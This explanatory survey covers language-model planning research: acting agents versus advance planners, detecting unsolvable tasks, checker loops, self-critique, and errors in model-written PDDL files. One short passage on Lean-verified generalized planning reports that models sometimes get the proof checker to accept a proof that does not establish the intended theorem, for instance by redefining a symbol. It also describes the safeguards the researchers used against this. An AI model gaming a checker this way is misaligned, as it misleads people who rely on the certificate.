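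Each task had a PDDL model that the language models never saw. They read a plain-English description that GPT-5 had written from the PDDL files and the researchers had checked by hand. Actions kept their meaningful names, but objects in the three familiar domains got random ones. When planning in advance, a language model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. When acting, it used tools that either reported on the situation or carried out one action. VAL checked every action against the PDDL model, and a single illegal action ended the attempt.

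The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) because they wanted to test prompting methods and agent designs that others had invented for such models. The study appeared in October 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Why acting need not be worse

An agent that can look before it acts might seem to have the harder job, since each mistake is final. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that it can always do at least as well as the same model planning in advance, provided it has enough tool calls. The proof describes an agent that copies the advance planner:

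1. It makes four tool calls to retrieve the goal, the objects, the rules for the actions and the current state. Together these contain everything in the written description.
2. It plans exactly as the advance planner would, without touching the environment.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then announces that it has finished, or declares the task unsolvable if that was the planner's answer.

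The simulator uses the same starting state and rules as the plan checker, so a plan that passes the checker in advance also works when the agent carries it out. Carrying out a plan takes one tool call per action, plus four to retrieve the task and one to finish. For a solvable task whose shortest plan has *L* actions, the agent could make 20 calls or 3*L*, whichever was greater. That is always enough for a shortest plan, which needs *L* + 5 calls, and it was also enough for every successful advance plan in the study.

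The proof shows that nothing in the environment forces an agent to do worse, but a real agent may still not think of planning first. The agents in the study wrote a little reasoning and one tool call per turn, a format that hardly encourages them to work out a whole plan before acting.

### What the agents did

Every model did worse when acting. The table gives the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

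| Model | Advance plan, direct prompt | Advance plan, best prompt | Acting, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o scored 77.5% when prompted to think step by step, but 40.0% as a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with tool calls. The 95% intervals are wide (65% to 90% and 25% to 55%) because there were only 40 tasks, but the drop appeared in all four models and all five domains.

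Illegal actions caused most failures. They occurred in 89% of failed advance plans and ended 84% of failed attempts at acting. Legal plans that missed the goal were much rarer, and only 1.3% of advance answers were malformed. The mix of failures varied between models. With a direct prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote legal plans for 45% of the solvable tasks, but only 25% reached the goal. With its best prompt, GPT-4o wrote legal plans for 80%, and nearly all of those reached the goal.

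The agents could have avoided many illegal actions by checking the current state, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts with at least one action, the agent never checked.

The agents rarely checked the state, which explains why they gained so little from their tools. It can't explain why they did worse than models that planned in advance, which had no tools for checking the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to each action too early, before they had a complete plan. Acting early was also riskier because an attempt ended at the first illegal action. The agents would have had a chance to recover if the environment had only reported the error, or if a checker had blocked illegal actions.

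More elaborate methods did not fix the problem. In one agent design, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action. Illegal actions ended 66% of this agent's attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% for plain ReAct, and it ran out of tool calls far more often. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state either. Another method, Tree of Thoughts, has the model plan in advance by developing several partial plans and keeping those it rates highest. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered success for three of the four models.

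Asking for step-by-step thinking raised three models' scores by 15 to 20 percentage points. No difference between prompts or agent designs remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but with 40 tasks, a difference had to exceed 20 points to do so. The data therefore can't rule out smaller, real gains from some prompts.

### Impossible tasks in the agent study

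The researchers created the ten unsolvable tasks by making small changes to solvable ones. In one Logistics task, they removed the only truck in the destination city, and in a server task they set a capacity below the demand. The models recognised that no plan existed in 32 of 360 attempts at such tasks (8.9%). They wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

Even the 8.9% overstates how general the skill was. Thirteen of the 22 correct answers from advance planners came from the Gripper task in which no gripper can pick up a ball. Each task had 24 advance attempts, so the planners recognised that task as impossible about half the time, but recognised the other nine in only 9 of 216 attempts, or 4%. Acting agents usually ended an impossible task with an illegal action. The strict rule may have cut short some attempts in which the agent would later have noticed it was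 making no progress.

### Proving that no plan exists

A valid plan proves that a problem can be solved, but to prove that no plan exists, a model or planner has to rule out every possible sequence of actions. Huang and colleagues faced this difficulty when they listed reachable facts and actions. For each entry, their program needed either a plan that reached it or a complete search that found none. One action in a grid domain remained unresolved after 600 seconds, so they couldn't count the action as unreachable.

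A proof of unsolvability doesn't have to list every state. It is enough to describe a set of states with three properties:

- the starting state belongs to the set
- no legal action leads from a state in the set to one outside it
- no state in the set meets the goal

If a set of states includes the starting state, contains no goal state and can't be left by any action, the agent can never reach the goal. In the Gripper task, one such set contains all states in which no gripper is free, no gripper holds a ball, and every ball is where it started. Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, dropping one requires a gripper that holds it, and moving changes only the robot's position, so no action leaves the set. The argument is just as short for a thousand balls and rooms. A description of such a set is a *certificate* of unsolvability, because a program can check the three properties without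 repeating the search.

Some impossible goals are also easier to detect than others. In the Gripper task, no action that picks up a ball ever becomes legal, even in the delete relaxation, where actions never make a fact false. A quick calculation such as h_add can therefore detect that the goal is impossible. It can't do so when the goal is to have block C on D and D on C, because in the relaxed problem the hand can stack C on D and then D on C, and both facts stay true. Proving that goal impossible requires considering how the two facts exclude each other. This difference may explain why the models recognised the Gripper task as impossible much more often than the others.

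Landmarks can help explain such results to people. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) proposes looking for a point that every plan would have to pass but none can reach. For the Gripper task, that point is holding a ball. Finding it requires knowledge of landmarks and reachability, the two areas where the small models in Huang and colleagues' study improved least.

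Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that certificates can grow exponentially with the size of the problem unless NP equals PSPACE. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether it has none, because a program can reverse its answer. If every unsolvable problem had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, the second question would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Plans can be exponentially long too, but in practice they are usually short. Wang and Abdulaziz credit earlier work by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert with certificates that stay compact for large classes of classical problems.

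Wang and Abdulaziz study temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. In one example, someone must mend fuses in a dark cellar by matchlight with one free hand. Their system translates the problem into a network of timed automata, a standard model of systems with clocks, and a fast search program looks for a way to reach the goal. If it finds none, it produces a certificate that the goal is unreachable, which a separate program checks. Wang and Abdulaziz proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, and the checker also has a machine-checked proof of correctness. A bug in the search program therefore can't lead the system to certify a solvable problem as unsolvable.

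### Newer models on impossible tasks

Few researchers have tested reasoning models on provably unsolvable problems, and there seems to be no published test of the frontier models of 2026 on unsolvable PDDL instances. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues still cite o1-preview's 27% in Blocksworld for comparison. Koussios and colleagues come close to such a test by asking whether a transition can ever fire, since the answers have formal proofs. But their questions make it clear that "never" is a possible answer, whereas a model given a planning problem has to consider that possibility unprompted.

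Other tests use everyday tasks for agents with tools, where impossibility is less exact. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made 400 unsolvable cases from 100 ordinary ones and recorded how often models refused to plan:

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Needed tool removed | Needed image unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
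| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

GPT-4o refused more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every category, although it planned much less well. Of the solvable tasks that required a complete plan, GPT-4o solved 19.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.1%. Better planners evidently aren't always better at recognising when to stop. However, the benchmark uses a language model to grade answers, so its scores are less certain than those from a plan checker.

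Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created impossible tasks by removing tools from existing benchmarks. They ran three models on the benchmarks and removed the tools that every successful attempt at a task had used, which produced 1,036 tasks. The nine models tested had to judge before starting whether each task was feasible, and stop if it was not.

GPT-5.5 did best but still wrongly continued with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, compared with 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73.9% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Splitting the work between a planning agent and an executing agent lowered the average from 54.6% to 17.5%, and turning on a model's reasoning mode also helped.

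Some of those errors may have been counted wrongly, because a task can still be solvable without a tool that every successful attempt used. People who checked a sample of the tasks confirmed just over 94% as impossible. GPT-5.5 also completed fewer of the original, solvable tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (51.1% compared with 59.6%), so a greater tendency to stop could account for part of its lead.

A model may stop because a task is impossible or because the task is too hard for it. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains language models to give one answer when a mathematics problem has no solution and another when the problem is beyond their ability. Cheng and colleagues' test has a single stop signal, so a model that stops because it finds a task too difficult gets the same credit as one that has noticed the missing tool.

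## Putting a checker in the loop, and what it can certify

In the experiments described so far, the checker graded a model's plan after the model had finished. A system can also run the checker before it releases a plan, and give the model another try if the plan fails. People may then act on a plan because it passed, so they need to know exactly what the check covers.

### The generate-and-check loop

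The Arizona State group calls this design LLM-Modulo and proposed it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). For a classical planning problem, it works like this:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a plan.
2. A checker such as VAL simulates the plan.
3. If the plan is valid, the system returns it and stops.
4. If not, the system adds the checker's report to the prompt, for example that action 3 failed because `clear B` was missing, and the model tries again.
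5. After a fixed number of rounds, the system gives up and returns no plan.

Every plan the system returns is valid, however poor the model is, because the checker has accepted it. This would hold even if a random string generator replaced the model, though the system would then almost never return a plan. The loop is therefore sound but not complete, and on an unsolvable instance it uses up its rounds without proving that no plan exists.

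*Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested o1-preview in such a loop on planning problems and on three scheduling tasks, each with its own checker: colouring a network so that no two neighbours share a colour, writing a travel itinerary within given constraints, and ordering visits to ten cities.

| Test | One attempt | With a checker | Rounds | Cost of one attempt | Cost with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
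| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.65% | 98.2% | 7 | $52.12 | $139.36 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $42.89 | $203.38 |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 94% | 10 | $26.65 | $56.16 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68.21 | $431.75 |
| Trip planning | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131.26 | $535.49 |

The total cost rose in every test, but the cost per valid plan fell in Blocksworld, from $2.00 to $1.29, because o1-preview solved 108 instances instead of 26. In Sokoban, the cost per valid plan rose from $6.13 to $8.47. The smaller o1-mini gained much less on both, going from 0.9% to 10% in Blocksworld and from 10.9% to 12.7% in Sokoban.

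A cheap model with many attempts can also beat a stronger model with a single attempt. On a set of calendar problems, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini reached 94% without a checker for $2.70.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see how the model used the error reports. Some of the gain may have come from having more attempts. A second loop that told the model only "try again" would have separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the error reports.

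### Models as their own checkers

Many tasks have no ready-made checker, so one option is to have the model review its own plans. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tried this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, reported much better results, and compared them with the earlier ones. All the problems have three to five blocks.

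| Model and domain | No critique | Self-critique | Self-critique, five votes | Real checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | – | 87% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | – | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

Self-critique raised GPT-4's score in Blocksworld by 15 points, while a real checker raised it by 47. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 produced no correct plans with self-critique. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the result with a real checker in both domains.

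Under the DeepMind prompt, the model had to check the plan one action at a time by looking up each action's preconditions, verifying that they held and writing out the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, the system added the plan and the critique to the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. In the version with votes, the model produced five critiques and the system took the majority verdict.

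These instructions account for most of the gain. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, about 56% of Gemini's first plans were valid. Ten rounds of self-critique raised that to 79.5%. The figure fell to 74.4% when the researchers left the domain rules out of the critique prompt, and to 64.0% when they also removed the three-step procedure, which is the one VAL follows. A prompt that only asked the model to verify the plan with a chain of thought reached 57.5%, hardly better than no critique.

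The two studies' results are compatible because the prompts differed as well as the models. GPT-4 received English descriptions, while Gemini received PDDL and 16 solved examples. Bohnet and colleagues also found large gains for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (68.0% to 89.5%) and GPT-4o (42.8% to 64.2%), but none in Blocksworld for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model. These were all ordinary language models from 2024. A reasoning model can already do this kind of checking in its trace, so a separate critique may add less.

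Even with voting, self-critique gives weaker assurance than the small gap in the table suggests. Gemini's most common error was approving invalid plans. With VAL in the loop, 8.5% of the problems remained unsolved, and VAL's output shows which ones. With self-critique, 10.7% of the final plans were wrong, and the model had approved many of them.

### A model writes the problem and a planner solves it

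A system can also leave the search to a planner and use the model to write the PDDL files. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues built such a system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) and later added results for GPT-5.4. A language model turns an English description into a structured summary and then into a domain file and a problem file. A planner such as Fast Downward then tries to find a plan. The model reads the planner's and validator's logs and chooses a specialised prompt for revising the files, such as one for syntax errors. It can repeat this step up to four times. Another prompt translates the finished plan back into English.

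The first four rows of the next table come from PlanBench and the last three from Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of everyday scheduling. Each score is an average over three runs of 50 problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
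| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, renamed | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The planner greatly helped GPT-5.4 on PlanBench but hardly helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. Neither model gained much on Natural Plan, which mostly requires fitting constraints together rather than finding a long sequence of actions.

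The scores are less exact than those from a plan checker. GPT-5-mini graded the answers by comparing an English version of each plan with a reference answer. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for a task varied by up to 12 points. It may also have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference, which could explain part of the large gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash without a planner. Checking the PlanBench plans with VAL would have shown which ones were valid.

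Translating problems into PDDL for a planner can also lower a model's score. In Sokoban corridors 90 to 100 squares long, using the planner raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The Gemini models were evidently better at solving the corridors themselves than at describing them to a planner.

Small models can learn the translation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write problem files for 13 domains. Before training, 76.3% of its files had correct syntax, but the planner solved only 9.7% of those. After training, the planner solved 80.1%, and up to five rounds of repair using its error messages raised that only to 80.7%. On 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, the small model and its planner succeeded on 87.3%,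 compared with 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 when those models wrote the plans themselves. But a planner can also solve a file that describes the wrong problem, so its success shows only that the file has a solution.

### A model writes a heuristic or a general program

When the PDDL files already exist, a model can write code that makes the planner faster. In the heuristics study described earlier, Corrêa and colleagues gave each model the domain file, the smallest and largest training instances, sample heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a list of common mistakes. The planner still takes every action from the PDDL rules, so a bad heuristic can waste time or keep the planner from finding a plan within its limit, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan.

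DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test instances in Pyperplan, compared with 243 for the standard FF heuristic in the same planner. The best standard heuristic in Fast Downward, a planner with much faster code, solved 324. DeepSeek-R1's 200 candidate programs cost about $6 in total. Seventeen of them crashed on every training problem, and the selection step discarded them.

In Spanner, where the FF heuristic leads planners into dead ends, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns each loose nut the nearest unused spanner and adds a large penalty for any nut without one. It solved 70 of 90 instances, compared with 30 for the FF heuristic. In Floortile, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved only four instances, while the FF heuristic solved ten.

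Some domains have a simple method that makes search unnecessary, and a model can write that method as a program. Testing such a program on examples leaves open whether it works on every instance. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and a proof that it always works. They used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proceeded as follows:

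1. A conventional program translates the PDDL domain into Lean.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol receives a strategy in pseudocode and writes a function `solve`, which takes a starting state and a goal and returns a plan.
3. The system runs `solve` on six small instances and checks the plans with VAL. If any fail, the model revises the function.
4. The model writes a proof, and Lean reports any errors for it to fix.

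The theorem is, for every starting state *s* and goal *g*:

if (*s*, *g*) is a valid instance, then `solve`(*s*, *g*) can be carried out from *s* and ends in a state that meets *g*

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a working program for each of the 13 domains in the test and completed the proof for 12, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Each of the 12 took between 9 and 54 minutes. Harder proofs required a sketch of many small lemmas, which the model proved and repaired one at a time. It found no proof for Transport, although its program solved every easy and medium instance from the 2023 planning competition.

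Models sometimes get Lean to accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended result, for instance by changing the meaning of a symbol. Stein and colleagues therefore rejected custom notation, required the exact wording of the theorem, searched for unproved assumptions and had a separate checker verify the finished proof from scratch.

Each proof covers infinitely many instances, which no test score can do. But people had to define a valid instance. In Spanner, the definition requires at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops, and the proof doesn't cover instances that break these conditions. The researchers also supplied the strategies, which they took from an earlier study and corrected where necessary. The approach also works only in domains with a simple general method, which nobody has found for Sokoban.

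### Valid according to which rules?

All these guarantees depend on a written description of the problem. VAL confirms that a plan reaches the goal, provided the domain file describes the actions correctly and the problem file gives the right starting state and goal. It cannot check either file against the world.

Suppose a robot has to replace the fuse in machine M, which is running. It can carry out `switch-off M`, which makes `power-off M` true, and `open-panel M`, which makes `panel-open M` true. The third action should look like this:

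```
(:action replace-fuse
  :parameters (?m)
  :precondition (and (panel-open ?m) (power-off ?m))
  :effect (fuse-new ?m))
```

Now suppose the model that wrote the file left out `(power-off ?m)`. The goal is `fuse-new M`, and VAL gives these verdicts:

| Plan | With the correct file | With the faulty file |
|---|---|---|
| `switch-off M`, `open-panel M`, `replace-fuse M` | valid | valid |
| `open-panel M`, `replace-fuse M` | fails at action 2, `power-off M` is missing | valid |

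The second plan sends the robot's gripper into a live machine. With the faulty file, a planner that guarantees shortest plans will return this plan, because switching off the power looks like an unnecessary step. A planner without that guarantee might still include the step.

Removing a precondition cannot make a valid plan invalid, since every action remains legal wherever it was legal before. Removing a goal fact can't either, so neither error produces an error message. Errors that make a task too hard are easier to catch. Jiang and colleagues describe a Logistics file that omits a connection between two locations, so the truck can't move and the planner finds no plan. A repair loop that relies on such failures will tend to fix files that make a task too hard and accept files that make it too easy.

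### How often models write the wrong problem

To measure such errors, a tester has to compare the model's file with a correct one. Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, does this for Blocksworld, Gripper and Floortile. It pairs English descriptions with reference PDDL problem files and tests whether the model's file is equivalent to the reference, so different object names don't matter.

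Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested four models on 300 Planetarium problems and discovered that 58 of the descriptions were themselves wrong. Leaving those out gives these error rates on the other 242:

| Model | Files that describe the wrong problem or fail to run |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% |
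| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 81% |

Across all 300 problems, the two Claude models wrote 187 wrong files. All 187 ran without an error, so a loop triggered only by error messages would have corrected none of them.

The faulty descriptions all came from Floortile. A template had inserted the robot's own name where its position belonged ("The robot is at tile robot1"), and it had reversed every statement about which tile lay above or to the right of another. These two errors affect 3,086 of the 6,172 Floortile problems in the test set. No one had noticed them because programs both wrote and scored the questions. The models had translated the text faithfully. When the researchers corrected the 58 descriptions, Haiku got 52 right and Sonnet 49.

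Having models review their own files raised every model's score on the constraint problems, but across planning, logic and constraint problems it broke 11.8% of the files that had been correct. Sonnet's score on the 300 Planetarium problems fell from 79.7% to 70.3%. The reviewing model had only the description and the file, and it often reported faults that weren't there.

Vaccarino and colleagues replaced the review with fixed tests, such as whether the file declares as many objects as the description mentions and whether each goal fact is reachable. Their system kept a revision only if it reduced the number of detected errors. It broke 1.3% of the correct files but raised the Planetarium scores by only 0.6 to 8.2 points. They acknowledge that the system can't detect a file that leaves out part of the problem and still runs, as happened in the fuse example.

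More demanding versions of PDDL give models more chances to make errors. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) covers tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. In the models' files, 99% of the actions matched the reference, but only about 24% of the durations, 10% of the dependencies between actions and 1% of the goals did. The planner could still solve such files and return plans that skipped required work. The models did much better when they wrote for a constraint solver, whose format requires fewer separate definitions.

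### What a success rate means at scale

If 98% of a system's plans are valid, about 2,000 of every 100,000 will be invalid. A checker would reject those 2,000, which is a great improvement if somebody can deal with the rejections. But it can't detect when a problem file describes the wrong problem. At Sonnet 4.6's error rate of three in 242, that would happen in about 1,200 of 100,000 files.

An error in the domain file, such as a missing precondition, can affect all 100,000 plans at once because every instance uses the same file. This also makes the file worth reviewing carefully, since an engineer who knows the machine can read a few dozen lines once instead of inspecting every plan.

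A perfect test score also leaves room for failures. If a system fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Invalid plans in 100,000 at that rate |
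|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.4% | 6,400 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner instances in the contest with planners, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.4%. GPT-5.4's perfect scores with a planner come from 150 trials per domain, which puts the upper bound at 2%, or higher if the three runs used the same 50 problems. Even a perfect score on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld instances would leave an upper bound of 0.5%.

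The calculation also assumes that the test problems are a random sample of those the system will meet later. Success on problems with five blocks puts no bound on failures with fifty, as o1-preview's results showed.

### Why another attempt may not help

Three independent attempts with a checker would raise a 50% success rate to 87.5%, but only if every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. It still averages 50%, but three attempts solve no more than one does. Real sets of problems lie in between. If the chance of success is *pᵢ* on problem *i*, *k* independent attempts solve

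average of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ᵏ

where *p̄* is the average chance. The two sides are equal for *k* > 1 only if every problem has the same chance of success.

Formalisation errors come close to the extreme case, because a model that misreads a description usually misreads it the same way again. On Planetarium, Haiku and Sonnet averaged 68.9% with one attempt and 71.9% when at least one of three attempts had to be correct. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, the second figure would have been about 80%, even allowing for the 58 problems that no model could get right. On one set of 500 logic problems, Sonnet's three attempts led to different answers in only seven cases.

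Switching to another model may not help either. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), three language models wrote programs for a constraint solver. Twelve problems accounted for 750 of the 837 wrong answers traced to broken constraints, and all three models failed on four of those problems. In one common failure, the program left out a constraint and the solver reported an optimal solution, so nothing prompted a revision.

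Feedback can make a later attempt more likely to succeed than the first. The next table compares the results of the o1 loops with those expected from independent attempts at equally hard problems, counting each round as one attempt.

| Test | o1-preview, expected | o1-preview, measured | o1-mini, expected | o1-mini, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 85% | 98.2% | 4% | 10% |
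| Sokoban | 61% | 43.6% | 37% | 12.7% |
| Graph colouring | almost 100% | 94% | almost 100% | 84% |
| Travel planning | 65% | 65% | 15% | 41.1% |
| Trip planning | 15% | 15.5% | 4% | 3.5% |

In Blocksworld, both models did better than they would have if their attempts were independent, so the error reports must have helped. A report that a block isn't clear shows the model what to fix. Both did much worse in Sokoban, where the checker may report only that the keeper can't make a certain push, when the real mistake was an earlier push that trapped a box.

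### From written problems to real tasks

The assumptions of classical planning may not hold in an office or a warehouse, so an agent's plan can be valid and still fail there.

With hidden state, the problem file has to describe things the agent hasn't seen or may have seen too long ago. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) tests this in Coin Collector, a text game in which an agent explores rooms to find a coin. Wrong guesses caused most failures when the models filled gaps in the file by guessing, but almost none when the models were more cautious. Outdated information remained a problem. In 96% to 97% of its failures, DeepSeek-Flash had left the agent's old location in the file. VAL would approve a plan that starts from a room the agent has already left.

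Chance weakens the guarantee even when the file is correct. If each action works as described 99% of the time, a valid plan of 20 actions succeeds in only 82% of cases. The agent has to compare the actual state with the predicted one after each action and plan again when they differ. Other agents can also make a valid plan fail, for example when another truck takes the loading bay that a delivery needs. To certify the delivery plan in advance, someone would have to write down what the other drivers can do, and that description could be wrong too.

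The hardest part to check is whether the goal in the file is the one people intended. In Natural Plan's trip-planning task, a traveller has to spend a given number of days in each city. The reference answers count a travel day towards both the departure and arrival cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only towards the departure city. The same reading would explain why GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on this task but more than 80% on the other two, and why a planner didn't help. A planner can satisfy either rule but can't determine which one the traveller meant. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%, so it probably read the instructions as the benchmark's designers did.
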